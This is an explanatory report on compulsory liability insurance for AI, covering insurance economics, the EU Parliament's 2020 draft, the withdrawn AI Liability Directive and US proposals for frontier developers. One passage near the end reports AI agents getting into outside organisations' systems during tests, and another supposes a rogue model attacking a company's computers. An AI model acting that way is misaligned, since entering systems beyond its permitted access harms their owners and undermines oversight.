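# Compulsory insurance in AI liability proposals and what happens if insurers withdraw

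## What a duty to insure does, and how insurers can leave

Compulsory liability insurance is a legal requirement to insure against other people's claims as a condition of carrying on an activity. Most US states require it of car owners, and some require hazardous waste hauliers and building firms to have insurance or comparable proof that they can pay claims. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed such a requirement for operators of high-risk AI systems. Legal scholars have since proposed one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters expect that victims will be paid and that insurers, with their own money at stake, will press firms to be careful.

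Both hopes depend on liability insurance, which private companies sell by choice. An insurer may raise its price, change its terms or stop selling it. A legislature that makes this insurance a condition of doing business therefore needs to know how it works, how it affects the firms that buy it, and what happens to the law if insurers withdraw.

### From premium to paid claim

Under a liability policy, the insurer charges a yearly premium and agrees to defend the policyholder against claims by third parties and to pay what the policyholder owes them, up to a limit. There are usually two limits, one for each event and one for the policy year. The most common policy for American physicians paid up to $1 million per incident and $3 million per year, according to *Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The policyholder pays the deductible,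 which is the first part of a loss, and anything above the limit. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated memo, describes policies in which defence costs also count towards the limit, leaving less for damages. A statute that requires "cover of 100 million" without specifying how legal costs and the yearly limit are treated may therefore secure much less than that for the victims of a second accident in the same year.

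Malpractice insurance is a useful model for AI because its claims are large, slow to resolve and hard to predict. Malpractice claims take more than five years to resolve on average, and some take eight to ten. In the meantime, the insurer invests the premiums. It sets up a loss reserve, its estimate of what it still owes on claims, and also holds a surplus of assets over liabilities as a cushion. GAO found that malpractice insurers try to keep the surplus roughly equal to a year's premiums, and state regulators watch the ratio between the two. An insurer that has lost part of its surplus cannot simply keep selling as much cover as before.

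Insurers also buy their own insurance from reinsurers. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the US state insurance regulators' association, defines excess-of-loss reinsurance as cover in which the insurer pays claims up to a stated amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. Capacity is the total that insurers and reinsurers together will commit to covering a risk. They ration it because of accumulation, the prospect of many losses at once from one cause, such as a fault in an AI model that thousands of firms use.

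An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from a policy's coverage. An insurer can add one by endorsement, an amendment that overrides the policy's general terms. Policies commonly run for a year, so the insurer has a chance to add exclusions at each renewal.

The policy's wording also matters a great deal for harm that surfaces late. An occurrence policy pays for events that happen during the policy year, even if the claim arrives many years later. A claims-made policy pays for claims that arrive while it is in force. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Types of Medical Malpractice Insurance Policies* (2008) gives an example in which a medical accident happens on July 1, 2002, the doctor learns of a possible claim and tells the insurer on July 1, 2004, and the patient sues on July 1, 2008. An occurrence policy for 2002 would pay. A claims-made policy for 2004 would pay if it accepts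 notice of potential claims, and one for 2008 would pay if it counts only actual demands for money. Either claims-made policy must also have a retroactive date, the earliest date of harm it covers, no later than July 1, 2002. A doctor who changes insurers between those years can be left without cover if the two insurers define a claim differently.

When the last claims-made policy ends, the doctor needs "tail" cover for claims that nobody has yet made. An insurer's departure can therefore leave a firm without cover for past conduct as well as future conduct. NAIC's definition of "claims-made" is narrower than the actuaries' because it requires both the event and the claim to fall within the policy term. A statute that permits claims-made cover should specify which definition applies.

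### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

The main economic argument for compulsory insurance concerns judgment-proof defendants, who cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the argument formally. The threat of damages influences a firm only up to the value of its assets. If a firm with assets of 10 million can cause a loss of 100 million, it can lose at most 10 million and others bear the remaining 90 million, so it takes only a tenth of the loss into account when deciding how careful to be.

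Suppose the chance of the accident is 1% a year and liability is strict, so the firm owes damages for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault. The expected loss is 1 million a year to society but only 100,000 to the firm. A safety measure that halves the chance is therefore worth 500,000 a year to society and 50,000 to the firm. If the measure costs 80,000 a year, the firm will not adopt it.

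Such a firm will also not insure voluntarily. Full cover would cost about 1 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the firm could otherwise leave its victims to bear. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk never buys insurance, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level. A legislature might therefore make insurance compulsory, because the firms whose cover would most benefit the public have the least reason to buy it.

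A mandate for full cover makes the firm pay for the whole expected harm in advance, through its premium. Whether it also makes the firm careful depends on whether the insurer can observe the safety measure. If the insurer can observe it and halves the premium for it, the firm will spend 80,000 on the measure to save 500,000. If the insurer cannot observe it, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the policy protects the firm's own 10 million. The firm will then refuse even a measure that costs 40,000, which it would have bought when uninsured. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care moral hazard.

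| Position of the firm | Its yearly saving from halving the risk | Buys the measure at 80,000? | At 40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay 100 million itself | 500,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Owns 10 million, uninsured | 50,000 | No | Yes |
| Fully insured, premium reflects care | 500,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fully insured, premium ignores care | 0 | No | No |

An insurer that cannot monitor the firms it covers still does some good. The premium reflects the expected harm, so a firm will drop an activity whose benefits do not cover the premium. But firms that go ahead with an activity will take less care.

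A mandate may also require less cover than the worst possible loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considered a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected loss is $1,000. A policy for $500,000 costs $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100, but saves the insured person $500 in premium if the insurer can observe the improvement. In that case, a higher policy limit strengthens the incentive to reduce risk, up to the size of the harm. If the insurer cannot observe care, even a policy too small to prevent bankruptcy slightly weakens the incentive, because the person has already spent the premium and so has less left to lose.

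In that last case, requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets can work better than insurance, because it leaves their own money at risk. But the rule is blunt. In the 1986 paper, Shavell imagined a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out operators willing to pay for the expected harm.

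A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care the courts require owes nothing. If the courts required the 80,000 measure in the example above, even the firm with 10 million would buy it, because doing so would free it from an expected bill of 100,000. Under strict liability, a firm owes damages for the harm it causes however much care it takes. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, concluded that a legislature should introduce strict liability only together with some guarantee of solvency. He criticised the European Union's environmental liability directive because it imposed strict liability for listed dangerous activities but left financial security to the member states.

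The evidence on whether insurance mandates reduce harm is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling firms as a case where compulsory insurance improved outcomes. Faure cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found that compulsory car insurance in the United States led to more traffic deaths. Both results are consistent with the theory, since car insurers traditionally saw very little of how each customer drove. Insurers that want to influence behaviour can use deductibles, individual pricing, inspections, safety conditions, and refusal to insure. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks these tools could work on frontier developers under a carefully drawn mandate, but others disagree.

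### Paying victims and improving safety

These two aims usually appear together in a proposal's preamble, but they can conflict. Shavell suspected that legislatures require insurance mainly so that victims get paid. He thought its effect on behaviour was the better justification, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. He cited a survey of the US tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. If compensation were the only aim, a legislature could consider insurance for the victims themselves or a public fund.

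Compulsory insurance laws often make payment to victims more certain by weakening the insurer's hold over the firm. An insurer disciplines a careless policyholder partly by threatening not to pay, for instance when the firm has broken safety regulations. Under a mandate, carrying out that threat would leave the victim without compensation. Legislatures therefore often bar insurers from raising such defences against victims. The insurer must pay, then try to recover the money from a policyholder who may not have it. Legislatures often forbid deductibles too. Each restriction gives insurers grounds to charge more or refuse cover, and Faure gives these restrictions as a reason why insurers rarely welcome compulsory cover for large risks.

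### Withdrawal by price, by refusal and by wording

Market withdrawal means that insurers stop offering usable cover, even if they stay in business. GAO documented every form of it in American malpractice insurance between the 1970s and the early 2000s.

Raising prices is the most visible way for insurers to leave. Between 1999 and 2002, the largest malpractice insurer in Florida raised its rate for general surgeons in Dade County by about 75%, to $174,300 a year. The largest insurer in Minnesota raised its rate for the same specialty by about 2%, to $10,140. Premiums can jump for reasons largely unrelated to the policyholder's conduct, such as lower returns on the insurer's investments. A price rise amounts to withdrawal once firms that must insure can no longer afford to.

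Refusing to sell coverage is a more obvious way to leave. Some large malpractice insurers stopped selling malpractice coverage altogether, and others cut back in several states. An insurer can also refuse selectively, by turning away one firm or industry or by declining to offer coverage above a certain limit.

Insurers can withdraw by changing a policy's wording, which leaves the policy in place but removes part of what it covered. Malpractice insurers did this when they began replacing occurrence cover with claims-made cover in the 1970s and 1980s. The change made a year's losses easier to predict but left policyholders exposed to claims made after the policy ended. Exclusions remove cover more abruptly, and some insurers now write them for AI. Withdrawal by wording is the easiest form to miss, because a certificate showing the insurer's name, the limit and the dates can look the same before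 and after the change. A regulator who checks only certificates may find every firm in compliance even when none has cover for the harm the duty to insure was meant to address.

### How a mandate changes the effect of a shortage

If a firm with no duty to insure loses its cover, it can carry on uninsured, put money aside, or pool its risk with others. American physicians formed mutual insurance companies in the 1970s, and by 2003 insurers that physicians owned or ran had around 60% of the malpractice market. Many large hospitals insured themselves. These arrangements let doctors go on working, but GAO warned that they carry a greater risk of insolvency, so patients were not necessarily as well protected as before.

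Under a mandate, the same shortage puts the firm in breach of the law. If the authorities enforce the duty, careful and reckless firms alike must stop the activity. If they don't enforce it, or suspend it, the activity continues and the people the legislature set out to protect may find nobody able to compensate them. Insurers become, in Faure's words, "the licensor of the industry", a role they were not elected to and, he adds, seldom want.

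How likely this is depends partly on the market. Faure reports that Germany seems to have had this kind of trouble with its Environmental Liability Act of 1990, which required owners of dangerous installations to hold insurance or another guarantee. The US Oil Pollution Act of the same year also required financial security, but sellers developed new products to meet the demand. Faure thinks the difference is probably due to the more competitive American insurance market. A mandate can therefore prompt sellers to offer cover, though drafters would be unwise to count on it. Faure also opposes requiring insurers to accept every applicant. An insurer that cannot turn away a dangerous firm loses one of its best ways to make firms safer.

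### Six questions to ask of any proposal

Most of what decides how a mandate will behave under strain lies in the answers to these questions.

1. Who must insure? The judgment-proof argument applies to a firm that can cause more harm than it can pay for and that can do something to prevent it. Several firms may have a hand in one AI system, and a duty on the wrong one adds a premium without adding much care.

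2. Against which harms? The case is strongest for harm to strangers. Customers who understand a product's dangers can take them into account when they buy, and for that reason Shavell thought insurance requirements tend to be undesirable where a firm's victims are its own customers. If the text does not name the harms, insurers' exclusions will settle the matter.

3. For how much? An answer needs a limit per event and per year, a rule on whether legal costs count against it, and a period after the harm during which cover must still respond.

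4. What proof counts? Financial security can mean a policy, a guarantee, a bond or the firm's own assets. It can also mean a captive, an insurance company that a firm sets up to insure itself. Faure would accept a wide variety, so that the state does not come to depend on insurers. Trout would bar pure captives from a mandate for frontier developers, since he wants an outside insurer with a reason to check on them.

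5. What follows if there is no cover? The firm might have to stop, or continue with a smaller policy, or turn to the state. A text that does not address the point leaves the firm in breach from the day its policy lapses.

6. Who may relax the duty? A legislature may take months to amend a statute, while an insurer can decline a renewal in an afternoon. Faure would let the licensing authority set the form and amount of security case by case. That allows a quick response to a shortage, and it also lets an authority under pressure from industry reduce the duty to almost nothing.

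## Reading the European texts: the 2020 resolution and the withdrawn directive

The European Union has never adopted a general duty to insure AI systems. The European Parliament came closest on 20 October 2020, when it passed the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) with a draft regulation of 15 articles attached. The draft never had legal force, because Parliament can only ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation. But it contains a fully worded insurance clause, which makes it a good first text for trying the six questions.

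A 2017 resolution on robotics had already favoured strict or risk-based liability, mandatory insurance and compensation mechanisms, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on liability and new technologies, whose November 2019 report assessed the difficulties AI creates for national liability law. Parliament cited both the 2017 resolution and the expert group's report in 2020.

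### Who must insure, and against what

Article 4 makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for the harm the system causes. The operator cannot avoid paying by showing that it took due care or that the system acted autonomously. It can plead force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. Under Article 10, it pays less if the victim was partly to blame.

Two kinds of operator must have insurance. The frontend operator, who has some control over the risk and benefits from running the system, must insure the system's operations. The backend operator, who continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support, must insure its own services. If a delivery company ran robots on software that another firm kept updating, the delivery company would be the frontend operator and the software firm the backend one.

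The software firm's duty to insure is unclear, and may be the least certain of any firm's, even though it is best placed to correct a faulty model. If the firm also counts as a producer under the Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on defective products, Article 11 of the regulation makes that directive govern claims against it, and Article 3 excludes it from the definition of "operator". Yet the insurance clause refers to "the backend operator" without that exception. A court could hold that the firm must insure for sums it would never owe under the regulation, or that the clause does not apply to it at all.

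Operators of the same system are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then recover shares from the others, according to how much control each had over the risk. If one operator cannot pay its share, the others must cover it under Article 12. An insurer would therefore have to set premiums that reflect both its customer's conduct and the chance that the other operators are insolvent.

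The draft covers death, injury, damage to property, and "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Parliament had mainly strangers in mind, such as people in a public square who do not know an AI system is operating near them. The economic case for a mandate is strongest for such people. But an "affected person" is anyone harmed who is not the system's operator, so customers can claim too, and Article 2 voids any agreement that limits their rights.

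These rules apply only to systems listed in an annex, and the annex is blank in the adopted text, so nobody could tell from it which firms would need insurance or how much capacity the market would have to provide. The Commission was to review the list at least every six months and amend it by delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers given to it by the legislature. Parliament wanted each assessment to start alongside the product safety assessment, so that no high-risk system would reach the market before the duty to insure applied to it.

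Paragraph 21 of the resolution would have undone some of that planning. In it, Parliament proposed that a system that had caused repeated serious incidents could be added to the list retroactively, from the date of the first proven incident. Its operator would then be strictly liable for a period when it had no duty to insure, and perhaps no policy. The draft articles do not include this rule, but anyone who revives the resolution should decide whether to keep it.

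### How much cover the ceilings imply

Article 5 caps an operator's liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm. If several people suffer harm in the same operation of the same system and their combined claims exceed the cap, each receives proportionally less.

Suppose that a robot injures ten people in one operation and each loses €500,000. Their losses total €5 million, but the operator owes only €2 million, so each victim receives €200,000. If the ten had lost property instead, they would share €1 million. Insurance must cover these sums to be "adequate" under Article 4, and such cover seems easy for an insurer to provide.

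However, the ceiling applies to each operation, and Article 3 does not define "operation". A fault in shared software could cause the same accident many times. If it caused one in each of 10,000 operations, the operator could owe up to €20 billion, but only up to €2 million if a court treated the whole episode as a single operation.

| Event | Total losses | Operator owes | Each victim receives |
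|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people injured in one operation | €5 million | €2 million | €200,000 |
| Ten people's property damaged in one operation | €5 million | €1 million | €100,000 |
| Ten people injured in each of 10,000 operations | €50 billion | €20 billion | €200,000 |
| The same 100,000 injuries, treated as one operation | €50 billion | €2 million | €20 |

*Each victim loses €500,000 in every row.*

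The €20 billion is an upper bound, since it assumes that every operation causes harm up to the ceiling. It may also be spread across many firms. If 10,000 delivery companies ran one robot each, each would owe at most €2 million for its own accident. A backend operator that served them all, and whose liability fell under the regulation, could be jointly liable for all the accidents. Its insurer would face the accumulation of risk that leads insurers to ration capacity.

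Parliament justified the low ceilings in recital 16, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It reasoned that the regulation concerned harm to one person from one operation, while the Product Liability Directive concerned a whole line of products with the same defect. This distinction is weak for AI because thousands of separate operations can depend on one model.

The draft has no yearly ceiling, and Article 4 sets no minimum yearly limit for the policy. Five serious accidents in a year would exhaust a policy that pays €2 million per event and €10 million per year, and the victims of a sixth would depend on the operator's own assets. The article does not make clear whether such a policy is "adequate" or whether legal costs may count towards the limit.

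The drafters also seem to have made a mistake over non-fatal injuries. Article 5(1)(a) caps compensation for them at €2 million, but Article 6(2) calculates it "within the amount set out in Article 5(1)(b)", which is the €1 million ceiling for property. An insurer writing a policy to the statutory minimum could not be sure which figure applied.

Under Article 7, a person can sue over death or injury for up to 30 years after the harm. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit is 10 years after the loss or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first. Article 4 does not specify how long cover must last, so a claims-made policy could satisfy it on the day of the accident and lapse decades before the last possible claim.

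### What counts as cover, and what follows without it

An operator need not buy a new policy if it already has enough cover. Article 4 accepts insurance that another EU or national law requires, so the owner of a self-driving car would not have to insure it twice. It also accepts "voluntary corporate insurance funds" that cover the amounts in Articles 5 and 6. The draft does not define this phrase, which might include a captive (an insurer the firm owns) or even money the firm has set aside. A firm that relied on either would have no outside insurer checking on it.

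Parliament worried that the market might not provide suitable insurance at affordable prices. In paragraph 24 it wrote that uncertainty about the risks should not make premiums "prohibitively high", and in paragraph 25 that a lack of data made it difficult for insurers to develop suitable products. It expected that insurers left to themselves would sell one-size-fits-all policies at disproportionate prices, and that operators would buy the cheapest. But in the same paragraph it rejected a publicly funded EU scheme as a way to fill gaps in insurance. Instead, it wanted the Commission to "work closely" with insurers on data and new kinds of policy.

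Recital 22 adds a limited exception by encouraging member states to set up temporary special compensation funds when an event harms many people and compensation would far exceed the ceilings. Such funds could also pay for harm from a system that is not yet on the high-risk list and therefore not yet insured. Neither case covers a listed system whose insurer has declined to renew. A recital also has less legal force than an article, and this one does not require member states to create a fund.

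None of the 15 articles sets a penalty for operating without cover, and none allows any authority to waive, reduce or suspend the duty to insure. Articles 8 and 9 deal with AI systems that are not high-risk, which remain subject to liability for fault. Articles 10 to 12 divide liability among the people involved. Article 13 governs delegated acts, and Article 14 requires a review every three years, for which the Commission would ask member states for data on accidents and insurance payments. Article 15 sets when the regulation enters into force and when it applies.

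An operator that lost its insurer would therefore be in breach as soon as the policy ended, and it would still be strictly liable for any harm. National authorities and courts would presumably decide whether it had to stop operating. The Commission's only direct way to relieve it would be to delete that type of system from the annex. But Article 4 permits deletion only when the system no longer poses a high risk, and a shortage of insurance is not evidence of that. Deletion would end both strict liability and the duty to insure, six months after the Commission acted.

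The draft also lacks provisions that make a mandate useful to victims in ordinary times. It names no authority to check policies and gives victims no right to claim directly from the insurer. Its only limit on exclusions is the word "adequate". A regulator or court would have to decide whether a policy with a broad AI exclusion met that standard, possibly after the accident.

### The 2022 directive imposed no duty to insure

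The European Commission responded to Parliament's request on 28 September 2022 by proposing a different law. The *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made it easier to prove claims under member states' existing fault-based rules. None of its nine articles obliges anyone to insure or introduces strict liability, so it is a mistake to cite it as a precedent for compulsory insurance.

Article 3 would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If a defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Under Article 4, on causation, the claimant would first have to establish that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court would then presume that the fault had led to the output,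 the hardest step to prove when nobody can explain how the system works. The defendant could rebut both presumptions.

The withdrawn directive mentions insurance in Article 5, its provision for a later review. The article would have required the Commission to report on whether strict liability was appropriate for operators of certain AI systems and on "the need for insurance coverage". The question of mandatory insurance would have waited until about seven years after the directive entered into force, because member states had two years to write it into national law and the report was due five years after that deadline.

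### Why the Commission postponed the question

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) considered an insurance mandate in detail as part of a comparison of three options. The first would only have made claims easier to prove. The second added strict liability for professional operators of certain risky systems, such as autonomous vehicles and drones, with or without a duty to insure. Victims could have claimed directly from the insurer, which is one improvement on Parliament's draft. The third combined the first option with a promised review of the rest.

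| Option | Estimated rise in yearly EU liability premiums | Victim's average saving on proving a claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easier proof | €5.35–16.1 million (15%) | €2,000 | 24 |
| 2. Easier proof and strict liability | €8.89–26.82 million (25%) | €2,500 | 21 |
| 2. The same, with a duty to insure | €12.44–37.57 million (35%) | €2,500 | 21 |
| 3. Easier proof now, review later | €5.35–16.1 million (15%) | €2,000 | 24 |

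*The Commission gave option 2 a single score, with or without the duty.*

The premium estimates are rough. The percentages make sense only if they apply to the AI-related part of liability premiums, since the whole EU market was worth about €42 billion in 2019. Together with the estimates, they imply that AI accounted for about €36–107 million of that. But the European Commission put the AI-related share at €10.57–32.21 million, which does not produce its estimates. The percentages are also assumptions, because few of the products were on sale yet.

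The figure is higher under a mandate because the European Commission expected a duty to insure to restrict insurers' use of exclusions and limits on cover. These are among the ways insurers manage a risk they do not understand, so they would charge more to compensate. The Commission expected this effect to fade as data accumulated.

The Commission scored each of the three options from −5 to +5 on six criteria. All three received 4 for efficiency, so cost did not decide the ranking. Option 2 lost one point each for legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. It lost the point for legal certainty because the Commission did not know which highly autonomous products would reach the market, or when, and so could not define precisely who would be strictly liable. Parliament's blank annex had the same problem. A duty to insure makes this worse because it is a condition of entering the market,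 so a firm has to know in advance whether it applies.

On coherence, the Commission noted that a business might be strictly liable for using an AI product but not for using an ordinary product that did the same job. On proportionality, it thought that making claims easier to prove might be enough to get victims compensated, which would make the stricter rules unnecessary.

The European Commission's scoring was not rigorous enough on compensation, which matters most to victims. The Commission wrote that strict liability with insurance could prevent uncompensated losses "even more effectively" than making proof easier, and that insurance would protect victims if the operator became insolvent, yet it gave all three options the same 4 points for compensating victims. One more point would not have put option 2 in first place, but the published totals understate what an insurance mandate would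 add.

Politics also influenced the Commission's choice. In the public consultation, 68 of 88 responding citizens supported fully harmonised strict liability across the EU. Among businesses, 35 of 84 opposed full harmonisation and 59 of 84 opposed a minimum standard. Options 1 and 3 tied, and the Commission chose option 3 partly because the promised review kept Parliament's idea under consideration. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, had objected that the two options appeared identical in substance.

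In its assessment, the European Commission held that a competitive market for AI liability cover "may safely be expected", with effective cover at moderate prices. Its evidence included a specialist broker and a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that helped AI providers guarantee their systems' performance. Such a guarantee protects the system's buyer but does little for a stranger whom the system injures. The Commission doubted that insurers could cover strict liability for every kind of AI, and it discarded that option early. For the narrower mandate, it estimated premiums on the assumption that insurers would sell the policies.

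### The insurers' objection

Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers' associations, opposed even the promise of a review. In its response to the directive, it argued that strict liability with mandatory insurance works only when the risks are similar enough and four market conditions hold: enough data, enough competition, enough reinsurance capacity, and insurers willing to provide the cover. It did not think AI met these conditions, because the term covers so many different products and uses.

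The federation expected that compulsory insurance would raise premiums and stop insurers from tailoring policies to new products. It added that insurers might be unable to offer affordable cover to every firm required to buy it, and that insured firms might take fewer precautions. It also pointed out that motor insurance works partly because a register shows who owns each vehicle, and that no comparable source shows who operates each AI system.

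Insurers have an interest in keeping their freedom to refuse customers, so a drafter should not treat this forecast as neutral. Insurance Europe also objected to the milder rules on evidence, saying they would deter insurers from providing cover. In the earlier consultation, as quoted by the European Commission, it had said that general liability policies usually already covered material damage from AI. The two positions are compatible, because an insurer may be willing to cover AI within a general policy that it can reprice or amend every year, but unwilling to promise a legally fixed amount to every operator on a list.

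The objection is weaker against a narrow mandate. A duty to insure delivery drones above a certain weight would cover fairly similar risks, and a public register could identify the operators. Insurers would still need data and reinsurance. The federation's conditions are therefore a reasonable checklist for each proposed class of system, but they don't rule out compulsory AI insurance altogether.

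### The withdrawal and the attempts at revival

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the directive. It took the formal decision on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* records. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it, and that it would consider whether to make a new proposal or take another approach.

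The announcement came just after a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Parliament was also divided. Its Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and asked for its rejection, according to the European Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*. The directive contained no duty to insure, so its failure is not evidence that insurers or governments defeated one. It does suggest that an insurance mandate would have had even less chance, because the member states could not agree on the easier question of proof.

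In a September 2024 study, Parliament's researchers argued that the Commission should take account of the 2020 call for strict liability, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported. In another, from July 2025, they recommended a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. The studies did not change the outcome, and on 3 December 2025 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* recorded.

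The subject returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law that left people and European businesses without full protection from such experiments.

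In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members asked the Commission to bring back AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, was enough. Answering for the Commission, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the directive's withdrawal on "big reluctance" among national governments and said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already dealt with parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

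### What applies from 9 December 2026

Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Chambers' *The EU’s approach to AI liability* explains that the directive extends the definition of a product to software and products that contain AI, and aims to ensure that the victim of a defective product can always hold at least one firm in the supply chain liable. Liability is strict, but the victim must still show that the product was defective. Bonneville's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* describes new presumptions that make this easier.

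The directive does not require manufacturers to insure, though many will do so anyway. The European Commission cited a 2018 evaluation of the old directive that found about 80% of manufacturers had liability insurance. But the other 20% may well include the judgment-proof firms.

The new directive also leaves out much of what Parliament wanted insured in 2020. It makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable for defects, while the 2020 draft applied to whoever ran the system, whether or not it was defective. The new directive also mainly compensates individuals. A company that loses money because another firm's AI agent broke into its systems will usually have to rely on national law and prove fault, without the help the withdrawn directive would have given.

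EU law already requires insurance for motor vehicles and for drones above 20 kg, including those steered by AI. For most other uses of AI, no EU law guarantees that the firm responsible will be able to pay compensation.

In October 2026, Stanciuc and Soares reported demands for liability rules, with no mention of compulsory insurance. A new act along those lines would increase what AI firms owe without ensuring that they can pay. Faure criticised the EU's environmental liability directive for the same combination.

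## Reading the proposals for frontier developers

The American proposals apply to frontier developers, a much smaller group than the operators in Parliament's draft. Some proposals are complete bills and others are a few paragraphs in an essay, and most leave several of the six questions unanswered. Proponents and critics also disagree about whether insurers would make these companies safer. The answer affects how much disruption a legislature should accept to keep a mandate in force when insurers don't offer enough cover.

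### Weil's "insurable layer"

Gabriel Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against the harms that private capital can pay for, which it calls the "insurable layer". This layer might include a rogue model's attack on another company's computers, but it would not include a disaster as costly as COVID-19 (an estimated $16 trillion in the United States).

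Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, had earlier worked mainly on liability. His proposed insurance mandate depends on liability because an insurer pays only what its policyholder owes. In 2025 a California working group's draft report suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, replied that insurance probably would not work without liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for a suitable rule, which is strict liability for creating powerful and poorly understood AI systems, as for blasting with dynamite.

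Weil would add the duty to insure to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress aimed at the largest frontier developers, so the duty would presumably apply to those firms. One policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year. The insurer would base the premium on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the firm's models were used. It would charge more where the risk was hard to judge.

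The insurer would reassess the risk whenever a developer started a new frontier training run or published a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), or when a model turned out to have capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. These triggers let an insurer respond quickly to new risks, but they may also let it withdraw cover in the middle of a policy year. A statute would have to specify whether a developer that lost its cover this way must stop a training run already under way.

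Weil does not specify how much coverage to require, only that the government would set minimums for different circumstances. He also leaves open whether the minimum for his insurable layer would be fixed or would follow what insurers were willing to sell. If it followed the market, it would fall whenever insurers withdrew, and firms would stay within the law while victims lost protection. If it were fixed, the protection would formally remain, but firms that could not buy enough coverage would be in breach. Weil does not say whether a captive insurer or a developer's own assets would count as proof, or who could suspend the duty to insure. He treats an unaffordable premium as a sign that the system is working, but makes no provision for insurers refusing to cover any developer.

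Some catastrophes would bankrupt the insurer too, so the premium would not reflect them. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones. This liability could reduce the supply of cover. Trout notes that insurers can already face lawsuits over the safety services they provide, which discourages them from offering these services. Limiting the liability to assessments the insurer knew to be false would make a reduction in cover less likely.

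### Trout's nuclear model and Bengio's call

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying the American rules for nuclear power. Frontier developers would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to insure against that liability. He suggests defining these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the people and property affected.

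Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if a business using the model contributed to the harm. Under Parliament's draft, several operators might each need cover for the same accident. If only the developer needed cover, insurers would commit less capacity to the same risk, but the business user would have less reason to take care. Trout accepts this drawback because research suggests that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

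He would cap the liability because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, but he would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. He thinks raising the cap much beyond, for example, $200 billion would reduce AI development without making firms more careful.

His 2025 article proposes terms for a statute. Only a few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, with about $2 billion or more in coverage for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not apply their usual exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure or for harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would also need a high financial strength rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best.

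Trout does not expect the market to supply the cover his mandate requires without help. After talking to insurers, he concluded that a few might sell limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6–10% of the limit per year. He thinks insurers probably would not offer limits much above $500 million. His mandate requires about four times as much cover as he expects them to offer.

He intends the gap to push developers into forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they failed to, the government would make insurers cover the developers through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market refuses.

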